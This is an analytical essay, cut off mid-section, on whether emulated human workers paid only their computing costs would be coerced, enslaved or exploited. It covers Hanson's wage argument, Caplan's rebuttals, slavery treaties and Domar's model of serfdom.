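# Consent, coercion and exploitation of emulated workers paid only the cost of running them

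## Emulated workers and why competition could push their pay down to running costs

An emulated worker is a person who runs as software. To make one, engineers would scan a human brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that handles signals the way that brain did. A good enough model would think, remember and talk like the person scanned, and could do that person's job. It would also be a file that could be copied cheaply, so whoever trains one emulated lawyer could have a thousand as soon as there are computers to run them on. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) argued that this would push wages down to little more than the cost of the computing needed to run the workers, and that some people would accept such a life and value it.

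Suppose he is right. The workers have agreed, they would rather exist than not, and their employers pay the going rate. Has anyone coerced them, does their agreement count, and is anyone exploiting them? The answers depend partly on how the wage got so low and who, if anyone, could have raised it, so the economics comes first.

### Emulations, copies and what they cost to run

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation matches the brain's outputs by any means. An emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of biological detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary, which might write convincingly in that person's style. Asked about a childhood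 memory missing from the diary, the model would probably invent one, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

An emulation is a person running as software that reproduces the workings of a particular scanned human brain. Hanson called this an "upload" in his early work and an "em" later. Nobody has made a human emulation. The best-known recent attempt to emulate a whole animal was a fruit fly that the startup Eon Systems ran in a simulated body in March 2026. Eon took only the wiring and the number of contacts between cells from measurement and predicted or assumed the rest, according to a Russian-language article, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026).

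The original is the person, either a biological human or an emulation, who agrees to be copied. A copy starts with the original's memories and character, then leads a separate life. Some copies would experience decades of life. Others would exist for a single task, perhaps an hour long, and then end, retire to a slow and cheap existence, or merge back into another copy if the technology ever allows it. Hanson (2016) calls these short-term copies "spurs" in *The Age of Em*. All the copies descended from one original make up a clan.

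Running cost means the yearly price of the hardware, energy and cooling that keep one emulation going at a given speed. The definition includes speed because Hanson expects the cost to rise roughly in proportion to it, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He also expects emulations to spend about as much on renting hardware as on powering and cooling it. Digital subsistence is pay that covers the running cost and almost nothing else. An emulated worker uses it to buy her own continued running, whereas a human on subsistence pay buys food and shelter.

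The whole debate assumes that emulations are persons with the same moral status as other humans. If they are not, underpaying them may not wrong anyone. Hanson offers little defence of the assumption. He observes that an emulation must act as if it had feelings, since it acts like its original, and that many people will therefore believe it has them. This is only a prediction about opinion. The economist Bryan Caplan complained at Econlib (2016) that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind while tacitly assuming that emulations are as human as anyone else. Caplan has a point, and the wage argument cannot supply the missing defence, because competition would push pay down in the same way even if the workers felt nothing.

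### The lawyer who agrees to a copy

Hanson's 1994 argument starts from a guess that designing a mind from scratch is so hard that people will learn to copy brains first, much as a programmer can move an old program to a new machine without understanding how it works. Human labour would then still be worth buying when the first emulations appear. If other machines could do the same jobs for less than it costs to run an emulation, nobody would hire one. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's later book attacked his assumption that emulations would come first. The rest of the argument can be assessed separately from that assumption.

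Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her paintings, her spouse and her job, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might plausibly agree if she judged that the copy would find its life worth living. Since the copy can earn a lawyer's wage, that judgement depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

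If lawyers earn well above that minimum, a copy can begin life in debt, without a benefactor. Someone lends it the price of its new brain and body, and it repays the loan from its earnings and still finds life worth living. The lender might be the original or an outside investor, and Hanson suggests in a footnote that the two sides could share the risk, as in a joint investment. Without such loans, copying can go only as fast as people with savings choose to pay for it. Once lenders are available, any gap between the wage and the minimum will pay for another worker, and copying is then limited only by factories, jobs to fill and the law.

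Hanson then considers the lawyer's own feelings about being copied. She may like the company of her copies and dislike the competition, but there is some lowest expected income at which she is willing to make another. As long as lawyers earn more than that, she keeps agreeing to be copied, and so do her copies, who share her character. Each new copy adds to the number of lawyers looking for work, so the wage falls until it reaches her threshold. It falls that far even if other lawyers have much higher thresholds or refuse to be copied at all. Hanson concludes that lawyers' pay falls to near the lowest wage that any such copyable lawyer will accept, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep it up.

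Pay can fall in this example without any lawyer becoming willing to accept less. A lawyer who insists on higher pay finds no clients, and someone who never insisted on it takes the work. Hanson says that many of the earlier lawyers are displaced, although there are now more lawyers than before, and a large fraction of them are copies of that one woman.

He expected several obstacles to slow the fall in wages. The lack of an ordinary body would handicap early emulations in some trades, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. A profession full of near-identical minds might do badly at work that calls for originality. People also learn most jobs from their co-workers, which takes time even for fast thinkers. Wages would fall later in some trades, but none of these obstacles would keep pay above running costs once there are enough trained copies.

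Hanson named two limits at which emulated workers' wages could stop falling. Wages would reach a values limit if almost no capable, versatile person thought copies worth making at the going wage. They would reach a subsistence limit if workers could not live on less, because any further cut in their standard of living would reduce their productivity so much that they could no longer earn even the lower income.

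He conceded that the values limit would hold if human values stayed as they are, since few of the people who would make productive emulations today would work at subsistence. He did not expect them to stay as they are. Among biological humans, a taste for large families spreads slowly; his example is the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children a family for a century. Copying passes on a person's outlook along with everything else, and at the speed of a factory. As wages dropped, the people still making copies would be those who value life even when it is hard, and their outlook would soon dominate the workforce. Lenders would hurry this along, because the best credit risks are capable people with what Hanson called "the most extreme and pliable values". (Whether willingness still counts for much once lenders have gone looking for it is a moral problem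 of its own.)

Subsistence, in Hanson's sense, covers more than electricity. If an emulation does poor work without rest, its subsistence includes rest. He expected selection to favour whatever, including leisure, brings a lineage of copies the highest long-run return on its investments. People too reluctant to copy themselves would end up with a small share of the wealth. So would people who copied themselves wildly for pleasure, though they would be very numerous for a time. He therefore denied that emulations would become as poor as possible, but he expected them to lose the "frills", meaning consumption that does not add enough output to cover its cost.

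### The same argument in numbers

An invented example shows how large these effects can be. Hanson once used the same two prices, $10 a year to create an emulation and a market wage of $100, in Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, where he warned that wages far above cost would tempt people to run secret slaves. Let yearly output in dollars depend on the number of workers, L:

output = 2,000 × √L

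Each worker has a running cost of $10, which covers worn-out hardware, power and cooling and includes no profit. The workers produce things using a fixed amount of land, machinery and energy supply, whose owners receive whatever output remains after wages. Returns diminish because output rises with the square root of the number of workers, so four times the workers produce only twice the output.

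The competitive wage is the wage at which supply and demand meet when no buyer or seller can set the price. A firm gains by hiring as long as one more worker adds more to output than she costs, so firms bid the wage up until it equals what the last worker adds. With this formula, the wage is 1,000 divided by √L, or $100 for 100 workers. Output is then $20,000, of which the workers receive $10,000 in wages and the owners keep $10,000. Each worker pays $10 to keep running and has $90 left.

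That $90 sets off the copying. A new copy could borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan and live comfortably, and so could the next one, at a slightly lower wage.

| Workers | Wage | Output | Total wages | Owners' share | Left to each worker after running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $90 |
| 400 | $50 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40 |
| 2,500 | $20 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $10 |
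| 10,000 | $10 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

Copying stops at 10,000 workers, when the wage has fallen to $10, because an extra copy would not earn enough to pay for its own computing. Output, the owners' share and total wages have all risen tenfold, but the wages are split among a hundred times as many workers, and all of the money goes on running costs. The workers now have nothing left to spend as they like, whereas the first 100 used to have $9,000 a year between them.

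This is the subsistence limit. Pay could instead stop falling at a values limit. If no capable person will make copies for less than $25, copying stops at 1,600 workers, and the owners get $40,000. If even one clan is then willing to make copies for as little as $10, and nobody can organise against it, pay falls to $10.

Growth does not help the workers in this model. If the land, machinery and energy double, copying continues until there are 20,000 workers, who again earn $10, while the owners' share doubles to $200,000. If everyone's productivity doubles instead, the economy ends up with 40,000 workers earning $10. Cheaper computers do not help either, because if the running cost falls to $5, rivals bid the wage down to $5. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a formal growth model. In that model, machines at first raise human wages by making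 people more productive, but once machines can replace people outright, wages may fall as fast as the price of computers.

Economists call such a situation Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. For the last few centuries, output has grown faster than population could, and wages in much of the world have risen. Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) explains that copying would reverse this, because the population of emulations can grow as fast as factories make computers. Caplan, one of Hanson's harshest reviewers, agrees on this mechanism. He regards the Malthusian model as a colossal failure for biological humans, but wrote at Econlib that it finally applies once minds can be copied like software.

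Wages in the example are exactly half of output, whatever the number of workers, only because it uses a square root. If L were raised to the power 0.8 instead, workers would receive 80 per cent. The owners' $100,000 is a figure for making comparisons, not a forecast. Hanson expects the share of world income that goes to wages to rise in an economy of emulations. When a reader of Caplan's review asked what all these workers would produce, he answered that a subsistence economy mostly makes the minimum required to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling, structure and communication.

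### What "they cannot be paid more" could mean

In this economy, 10,000 workers are paid $10 each. The economy has the resources to pay them more, but a single firm that competes with others cannot do so. On one condition, the same is true of the market as a whole.

Suppose the economy is split into 100 identical firms, each with 100 workers and a yearly output of $2,000. Each firm pays $1,000 in wages, or $10 per worker, and $1,000 to rent its land, machinery and energy supply at the market rate, so it has nothing left over. If one firm raises pay to $15 per worker, its wage bill rises to $1,500 and it loses $500 a year. It can cut its staff to about 44, the number at which the last worker still adds $15 of output, but it will still lose about $333 a year, and rivals that pay $10 will take its place.

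A firm that owns its land and machinery outright has no rent to pay, so it could give its workers $500 of its yearly $1,000 and stay open. Its owners would make less than they could by renting the property to someone else, and competitors who reinvest everything would outgrow the firm. Those may be good reasons to refuse a raise, but the raise is still possible, and an owner who claims to have no choice is exaggerating.

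Suppose all 100 firms now agree to pay $15, a wage at which they want about 4,444 workers in total. A copy still costs only $10 to run, so willing originals have reason to make more copies, and the new copies, finding no vacancies at $15, offer to work for $14. A commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias argued that an emulation who earns more than her computing costs will lose the job to a similar one, perhaps her own copy, who asks for a cent less, and so on until the wage equals the cost. The agreement among firms can last only if something, such as a minimum wage or a pact between clans, limits copying or stops firms from accepting the cheaper offer. Hanson says that strong global coordination could regulate copying, though he thinks it would need surveillance that is hard to manage.

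The economy could afford to pay the workers more than their running costs. Output is $200,000 and running everybody costs $100,000, which leaves $100,000. If the owners took nothing, that would give each of the 10,000 workers another $10 and double their pay. A raise to $15 would leave the owners with $50,000. Caplan makes a parallel point about biological humans in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*. He and Hanson agree that wages for humans and machines alike fall to subsistence, yet the humans go on consuming far more than that because they own much besides their labour. A typical emulation owns very little, so little of the wealth would reach it.

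Sharing out the owners' income would not be enough, however, to keep workers' pay above running costs. Suppose a law gave every worker an equal share of total output but left copying unrestricted. With 10,000 workers, each would get $20, twice the running cost, so new copies would still be worth making until there were 40,000 workers. Output and running costs would then both be $400,000, leaving nothing to spare for workers or owners. At that size, the economy really would lack the resources to pay workers more. A higher standard of living for emulated workers therefore requires both a claim on income that now goes to owners and some limit on how many new people can share that income.

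### What *The Age of Em* changed

Hanson's 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, keeps the mechanism of his 1994 essay. The essay relied on the one lawyer who would accept the least pay, while the book gives more weight to the number of competitors. Once employers can choose among emulations of 1,000 different humans, and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to those minds, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities. In a passage that Caplan quotes at Econlib, he says this assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

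He broke the wage into parts in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*:

wage = hardware and its running + (cost of training one worker ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job

The middle term depends heavily on how many copies work in the trade. Training that costs $10,000 adds $1,000 to what each copy must earn over its career if ten copies share the cost, but only $1 if 10,000 do. Specialists whom few employers need would therefore earn noticeably more than running cost, unlike workers in mass occupations. Most of today's pay differences that don't come from training would disappear. A brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as a mediocre one, so brilliance would no longer be scarce, and Hanson expects firms to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do at today's wages.

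The book gives short-term copies a much larger role than the essay gave anything like them. Hanson expects them to do most of the work. He explained to io9 that an emulation who works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for all twenty-four, while a copy who works eight hours and then ends needs a third as much. At the running costs used above, the same hours of labour would cost about $3.33 a year instead of $10. In the book he puts the saving at a factor of two or three.

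That changes what subsistence means. An emulation who wants evenings has a running cost perhaps three times that of her rivals, who exist only during office hours. What saves her, when anything does, is that she learns. A short-term copy takes whatever it picked up about a client or a tool with it when it ends, and Hanson answered one of Caplan's readers, who wondered why anyone would leave an emulation running after it had finished its task, by saying that in many jobs workers learn usefully over time about customers, tools and suppliers. In jobs without much to learn, competition would favour workers with no life outside them. (The numerical example ignores all this and treats every worker as running the whole year.)

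In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk given while he was working on the book, Hanson (2012) described a plumber with an unusual working day. Each morning a thousand copies of him appear, each does a two-hour plumbing job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor has the rest of the day off and does the same again the next morning. He remembers working two hours a day, but he and his copies spend nearly all their combined running time at work, so a survey of such plumbers' job satisfaction would be hard to interpret.

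Hanson also argues more forcefully in the book than he did in 1994 that poverty in this world would not feel like poverty in ours. Emulations at digital subsistence need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or physical pain. They would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, since good scenery costs little compared with running the mind that sees it. They would have little leisure, though, because he guesses they would work twelve hours per subjective day.

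### How close to running cost?

Summaries of Hanson's book usually make emulations' wages sound barely enough to survive on. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* has most emulations earning just enough for their energy and rented hardware, and Slate Star Codex defines their subsistence as the minimum needed to rent the computer. According to Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016), emulations in Hanson's scenario have some ability to restrain wage competition, though less than they would like. The reviewer worried about whether this would leave their wages 50 per cent above subsistence or only 1 per cent, and thought that Hanson hints at 50 and that the difference is important.

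In the example, a wage 1 per cent above running cost is $10.10, and about 9,800 people have work. A 50 per cent margin raises the wage to $15 and cuts the workforce to about 4,444. Four times running cost, the upper limit of Hanson's estimate, is $40. At that wage only 625 people have work, but each keeps three quarters of her pay after covering her running cost, so "digital subsistence" is the wrong name for it. Hanson's factor of four therefore covers both a workforce with nothing to spare and one that is fairly comfortable by its own standards.

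The undercutting argument for pay at the low end is strong where many clans can do the same work. Any surplus is a reason to make another copy, and a clan that holds out for more loses the job to one that does not. When someone doubted that copies would undercut a worker with a surplus, the commenter at Overcoming Bias asked him what would prevent it, which is a fair question for anyone who expects comfortable wages in an unregulated market. Caplan's review gives another reason to expect low pay. He argued that employers would choose whom to copy and would pick the most "robot-like" people available, humble workaholics content to serve, who would be unlikely to hold out for $15.

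The last two terms of Hanson's wage formula could keep pay above running costs, because wages must cover training and make it worthwhile to enter a trade where a rival is already established. In a small specialism with two or three suitable clans, the wage could stay well above cost for as long as no other clan trains for it. Wages also fall only as fast as factories can supply hardware for new copies. Caplan thought Hanson's growth rates, with the economy doubling every month or faster, wildly optimistic given zoning, regulation and scarce resources. If he is right, wages could take a long time to fall from $100 to $10, and a whole generation of emulations might live and work on wages somewhere in the middle of the table. In *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, Dourado accepted that the wage equals the cost of renting a machine for the task and called Hanson's straightforward economics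 exactly right, but suspected that people's actual behavior could change the outcome.

No labour market has ever contained people who can be copied, so all of this is theory, and it predicts the direction of wages better than the level at which they would settle. Wages close to running costs seem more likely in mass occupations with free copying, many competing clans and plentiful hardware. If any of those conditions changed, a margin of 50 per cent or much more above running costs would not be surprising.

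Bayesian Investor also questioned whether such workers are poor at all. One could equally describe them as rich by present standards but with very high living expenses, and the reviewer saw no objective unit of value that would settle which description is right. Though it would be a quibble for biological workers, the point has some force here because the expense is the worker's own existence, and the virtual comforts that come with it are nearly free.

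Pay even 1 per cent above running costs may be worth having, because it lets an emulation save, which she could not do on running costs alone. An emulation who costs $10 a year to run and earns $10.10 can save a dollar in ten years. Slate Star Codex worked out how an emulation with such small savings could retire by slowing down. At a thousandth of normal speed, she would cost one cent a year, which a dollar invested at 1 per cent interest would cover indefinitely. She would experience about a week every twenty years. In practice she would need more than a dollar, because slow minds take up as much memory as fast ones, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out, so her running costs would not fall in proportion to her speed.

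## Slave, debtor or free worker: what kind of labour arrangement it is

So far the emulated worker has collected her own wage and spent $10 a year of it on her running cost. An owner would pay that $10 and keep the rest, which is $90 if her wage is $100 but nothing if her wage is $10. In the second case a free worker and a slave could have identical bank balances, so telling them apart requires asking who controls what.

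### Four packages of rights

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights. A slave is someone for whom all three of these rights belong to somebody else. Hanson sorts the ways owners have used these rights into four packages.

Under full control, the owner dictates the work and enforces it with pain or the threat of pain. Hanson's examples are rowing a galley, digging silver and picking cotton. An emulated example would be a firm that copies a bookkeeper without asking her, runs the copy on a locked server, sets her every task and hurts her when she misses a quota. If the copy's work would fetch $100 a year on the market, the firm makes a $90 profit.

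Under mixed control, the worker decides many details herself, is rarely subjected to pain and keeps some income or status. Hanson says it was more common for domestic slaves, for slaves with good chances of escape or sabotage, and in complex jobs. Suppose the firm also owns a copy of a software designer, lets her plan her own day and gives her $10 of the $90. She could save it and eventually buy her freedom. According to Hanson, free people accept much the same arrangement for short periods when they take an ordinary job, and the main difference is that they can change jobs more easily.

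A worker under the debt package owes a fixed sum, a share of her income or both, but mostly chooses her own job and home. Hanson includes sharecropping, taxation and the payments that many slaves in southern American cities made to their owners. An emulated copy fits this package if she borrowed the price of her hardware and repays it from whatever work she finds.

In the ransom package, the owner sells the rights back to the worker or her associates, often on credit. Suppose the bookkeeper's clan discovers her on the locked server. If the owner expects to clear $90 a year from her indefinitely, and money earns 5 per cent, he will want about $1,800 for her. If her market wage is $20 a year, he will want $200, and if it is $10, which only covers the cost of running her, the rights are worth nothing. Unlike the captor of a biological person, the owner can also take the ransom and secretly keep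 a duplicate.

Hanson thinks full control is the main reason to dislike slavery, and that the other packages are not strongly objectionable when they result from free choices. Many arrangements fail that condition, including the software designer's, which she never chose. Her owner could also put her under full control at any time.

### What the treaties would catch

The main treaties on slavery and forced labour protect persons, so they would not protect an emulation whom the courts regarded as software. The discussion below assumes that the courts accept that she is a person.

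Under the 1926 Slavery Convention, slavery is the condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". A supplementary treaty in 1956 and the International Criminal Court's statute in 1998 kept that definition in substance, according to a note on the United Nations' *Slavery Convention*. The 1930 Forced Labour Convention (United Nations, 1949) covers work only if it is exacted "under the menace of any penalty" and the worker has not volunteered for it.

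The 1956 United Nations treaty adds debt bondage. This arises when a debtor pledges their own services, or those of "a person under his control", as security for a debt, and either the reasonable value of the work does not go towards paying off the debt or the length and nature of the work have no set limits.

An emulated worker might rent her own hardware, be able to move her file to another computer and be free to leave her employer at a month's notice. She meets none of these definitions, even if she earns only $10, because low pay is not part of any of them. Her host will stop running her if she stops earning, and it is disputed whether that counts as the menace of a penalty. Even if it does, she is a forced labourer only if she also did not offer herself voluntarily.

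"Penalty" has a wide meaning, however. *Forced labour*, a reference article on business ethics, counts psychological coercion and keeping a worker's identity papers as penalties. An employer who held the only copy of an emulated worker's file would be doing something similar to keeping her passport, but more restrictive, because a person without a passport can still walk out of the building. A right to resign is therefore of little use to an emulation who cannot take her file with her.

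A worker is not in debt bondage merely because she owes money for her hardware. If she can repay the loan from any job, she has pledged money and not her services. If the lender requires her to work for him until she has paid, whether she is in debt bondage depends on the terms.

Suppose the hardware costs $20 and lasts four years. Her running cost of $10 a year is then $5 for wear and $5 for power and cooling. The lender charges 5 per cent interest. At a wage of $20 a year, she can repay $15 a year and clears the loan in the second year. At a wage of $10, she can repay only $5 a year and still owes $2.76 when the hardware wears out. She then has to borrow another $20 to go on running, and after eight years she owes $6.11.

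A lender who foresaw this would not make the loan, so new lending would stop while pay still covered the interest. The problem arises for a worker who borrowed when the wage was $20 and then saw it fall to $10. If her contract ties her to the lender until she has repaid the debt, her work has no foreseeable end, and she has a strong case that this is debt bondage, even though she signed willingly and nobody cheated her. The definition also covers a lender who credits her with only $10 for work worth $20, because the full value of her work is not going towards the debt. Her consent does not protect the lender, because the definition of debt bondage, unlike that of forced labour, makes no exception for people who volunteer.

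The words about a person under the debtor's control could matter a great deal for emulations. They almost exactly describe an original who borrows money to make a copy and offers the copy's labour as security. A court would have to decide whether a newly made copy is under her original's control, which is a separate question from whether the original can consent for her.

The 1926 definition of slavery applies most directly to a worker whose employer may copy, pause or delete her, since these are things owners do with their files. The definition requires only some of the powers of ownership and makes no exception for consent, so a worker could meet it even if she agreed to the arrangement and was well paid. But somebody must *exercise* the powers, so it is arguable whether the definition covers an employer who has them under the contract and never uses them. A hosting company that switches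 off customers who stop paying is also a doubtful case. If customers can move their files elsewhere first, the company resembles a landlord more than a slaveholder. The landlord comparison does not fit an employer who holds a worker's only file and duplicates her whenever business picks up.

The preamble to the 1926 Slavery Convention, in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Series No. 778*, gives as one aim preventing forced labour from turning into "conditions analogous to slavery". This implies that one of these categories can become another.

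### Would most emulated workers be slaves?

Hanson and Caplan argued about this in 2016. Hanson did not rule out slavery but saw no good reason to expect it for most emulations. Caplan thought a large majority would effectively be slaves, with little human personality, and set out his reasons as a series of numbered premises. (He doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he regards this as an excellent outcome for humans, who would be rich and safe.)

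Caplan (2016) argued that most people and their legal systems would not see emulations as human. People feel some sympathy for other mammals, but he expected them to treat emulations worse than mammals, more like videogame characters. His evidence was largely *Twilight Zone* episodes in which attitudes change as soon as someone turns out to be a machine. One of his readers reasonably objected that other stories show people feeling guilty about hurting robots.

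Hanson gave a better reply in *Caplan Debate Status*. He argued that because the first scans would destroy the brain, people would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment as emulations; otherwise, someone would have to kill them against their will. He also expects the first people scanned to be high earners at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. But this shows only what volunteers would believe, and they could be wrong about what happens to their files later. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, one productive slave could be copied to fill a whole sector of the economy.

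Caplan next assumes that humans will at first control which brains they copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake up, and that they will do whatever is profitable if neither morality nor law restrains them. He thinks slavery would be profitable because a worker's threat to quit greatly affects who gets the money. An employer has to match the $100 that other firms would pay a bookkeeper who can leave, but the owner of the locked server does not.

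Hanson's main objection is that slaves do complex work badly. He argued that research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine and physical labour. Caplan answered that the research covers workers who can quit, and would if anyone hurt them. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. This single case is a poor test of fear alone, since physicists might also work hard out of patriotism or interest in the problem.

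Hanson and Caplan both accept that owners tended to treat skilled slaves less harshly than field hands. Hanson, in *My Caplan Turing Test*, reads the literature as showing that harsher treatment would not have earned the owners much more. Caplan thinks the owners didn't know how much a skilled slave could produce, and punishment works better when the owner knows what each slave can do. In his reply to Hanson, he pointed out that an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile has to kill nine slaves in ten.

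Copying could supply that knowledge. Caplan would make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives and see what they achieve. The owner could then threaten to torture any later copy that fell short of that standard. This is his most original argument, and it works well for bookkeeping, where one year's accounts are much like the next. It works less well for devising new legal arguments, because earlier tests don't show how good an answer to a new problem could be. An owner could set five copies to work on each new problem and compare the results, but that would cost $50, which is profitable if the market wage for the work is $100 but not if it is $20.

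Better measurement would not help if fear itself spoils careful work. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 2009) studies unfree labour, so Caplan's point about quitting does not apply. It compares pain and supervision with ordinary rewards, in work that mainly needs effort and in work that mainly needs care, and uses the difference to explain how masters governed slaves and when they freed them. If terror were the best motivator in every job, the kind of work should have mattered less.

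Caplan's remaining premise is that owners would breed emulations for docility, as farmers do with animals, and so would have little reason to fear an organised rebellion. A docile slave is more profitable because her owner need not spend anything on frightening her. Hanson replied that docility could be such a high priority only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, which would itself be a reason to prefer free workers. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson added that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like, and asked Caplan for citations. His own reading turned up no data on docility in slave prices. It did show that buyers in the American South paid more for a slave with a guarantee against running away, which seems close to what Caplan had in mind. (Whether breeding people to be willing would make their servitude better or worse is a moral question that neither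 of them settled.)

### Why debt might replace slavery

Hanson argues that debt "should be good enough". Suppose fear halves the bookkeeper's output to $50 and guarding her costs $1 a year on top of her $10 running cost. Her owner clears $39. If he sells her freedom to her on credit, she produces $100 and can pay him up to $90. Both could gain, so a purely greedy owner should prefer a debtor to a slave wherever fear reduces output this much. Hanson also thinks emulations who fell on hard times could run more slowly and stay free, rather than sell themselves as people sometimes did in famines.

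The argument holds only if the owner can collect the debt. Someone who copied the bookkeeper illegally cannot free her and then demand payment, because she would go to the police. Debt could therefore replace legal slavery but not hidden slavery.

Debt is less comforting than Hanson makes it sound. A debtor who hands over $90 of every $100 for as long as she runs may be little better off than a slave under mixed control. Hanson estimates that 0.3 per cent of the world's people are in slavery today, mostly in forms of debt bondage.

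Robin Hanson's history also needs correcting. The economic historian Bradley Hansen, whose surname differs by one letter, replied to him in a blog post, *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016). Slaves made up between 25 per cent (Tennessee) and 57 per cent (South Carolina) of the population in the American South, Hansen pointed out, not about 10 per cent as Hanson had written. Hansen also knew of no historian who regards indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery. Hanson had suggested that southern owners may have failed to turn slaves into debtors because credit markets worked badly, and Hansen replied that well-developed credit markets helped people buy slaves. That does not prove that slaves could have borrowed to free themselves. Still, slavery flourished where credit was plentiful, so good credit markets alone do not guarantee that debt will replace it. Hanson's other explanation, that full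 control was especially productive on plantations, fits the history better.

### When owning a worker pays

In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) proposed a condition under which masters would want slaves. He began by asking why Russian peasants, who were free before 1550, were serfs a century later. The state had granted its soldiers land to live off. But land was plentiful and peasants were scarce, so landowners competed for workers, and wages took almost everything the land produced. The landowners could get an income only by stopping the peasants from leaving, and the government did this for them. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two can.

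He also worked out when an owner would free his slaves. Let Pf and Ps be what a free worker and a slave produce, Wf the free worker's wage, and Ws the cost of keeping and supervising a slave. The owner frees his slaves only if

Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws

An owner gains by freeing slaves only if freedom raises output by more than it raises the cost of labour. When population growth pushes wages down to subsistence, a free worker costs little more than a slave and is probably less trouble, so slaves, as Domar put it, "become free provided they stay poor".

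With a running cost of $10 and $1 for guarding, the condition gives these results for an owner who sells the slave's work at the market rate:

| Free wage | Owner's yearly gain if a slave produces as much as a free worker | Share of a free worker's output at which the owner breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $89 | 11% |
| $50 | $39 | 22% |
| $20 | $9 | 55% |
| $15 | $4 | 73% |
| $10 | −$1 | 110% |

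When free workers earn $100, even a sullen and incompetent slave is profitable, but when they earn $10, a slave has to outperform them just to cover the cost of guarding her. This supports Hanson's position over Caplan's in the long run, if wages fall as far as Hanson expects, but it supports Caplan's at the start, when wages are still high and, by his account, humans control the copying.

Hanson's warning about secret slaves rests on the same reasoning. In an Overcoming Bias post that quotes Paul Krugman's summary of the Russian case, he warned against minimum wages and limits on copying because both would keep wages above running costs. He argued that people could copy workers against their will into secret computers and torture them into working, and that finding them might mean inspecting every object large enough to hide a computer. He thought letting wages fall to near subsistence would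 be far more robust.

Hanson's warning that a minimum wage would make hidden slavery profitable is sound. Domar noted that slave-breeders in a land of plenty kept making money partly because humans can only have children so fast. Copying removes that limit, so slaveholders who copied freely would soon drive the wage down and destroy their own profits. A rule that keeps wages high protects those profits for anyone who secretly breaks it. The temptation depends on how high the wage is, though. To make $1,000 a year, a criminal needs about 11 hidden slaves when the wage is $100, but 250 when it is $15, and 250 are harder to hide. The warning is therefore a serious objection to a very high minimum wage but a weak objection to a modest one, particularly as Hanson's remedy is to leave every free worker with nothing to spare.

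Historical evidence partly supports Domar's hypothesis. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, studied 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found that more land per worker increased coercion, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Domar admitted that his hypothesis could not explain England after the Black Death, when labour became scarce and serfdom did not return. He suggested that the landowners there were too divided to get the government to act. Conning, in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, formalised the hypothesis in a model where the outcome also depends on who owned the land to begin with. For emulations, the equivalent would be who owns the computers and the scans. A hidden slaveholder would need less help from the state than a Russian landlord did, because a locked server prevents escape without any law against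 leaving.

Domar's condition also assumes that the owner cares only about money. In a footnote, Domar allowed that people might go on keeping slaves when wages are at subsistence level, either for prestige or because a slave is more reliable than a hired worker. Hanson suggested that humans with a "passion for domination" might force emulations into extreme docility even if this made them less productive. Low wages deter only owners who care solely about money, and they make control cheap for owners with other motives. In the example, owning a slave who works as well as a free person costs $1 a year more than hiring a free worker.

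A commenter on Hanson's post argued that when emulations earn only 0.1 per cent above subsistence, even the slightest spending on monitoring would wipe out the profit from enslaving them. The commenter added that an owner could reduce the cost of coercion by raising one emulation under brutal punishment, copying her many times and only pretending to be ready to punish the copies. The cost of terrorising one person would then be spread over all of them.

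## Whether "work or be switched off" is a threat or an offer

A firm copies a bookkeeper and runs the copy on its own server. It tells her that it will keep paying the $10 it costs to run her if she does its accounts, and will switch her off if she doesn't. The forced-labour treaty leaves open whether this counts as the menace of a penalty. That depends on whether the firm is making a threat or an offer, and the firm's wording doesn't settle which it is.

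The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* illustrates the difficulty with "Your money or your life". A robber who says this in an alley is making a threat, while a drug company selling a cure may be making an offer that saves the listener. Both propose to do something if and only if the listener does something else, so the difference must lie in how the listener would have fared without the proposal, which philosophers call the baseline. A threat leaves the listener worse off than the baseline if he refuses, while an offer leaves him better off if he accepts and no worse off if he refuses.

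### What would have happened, and what should have

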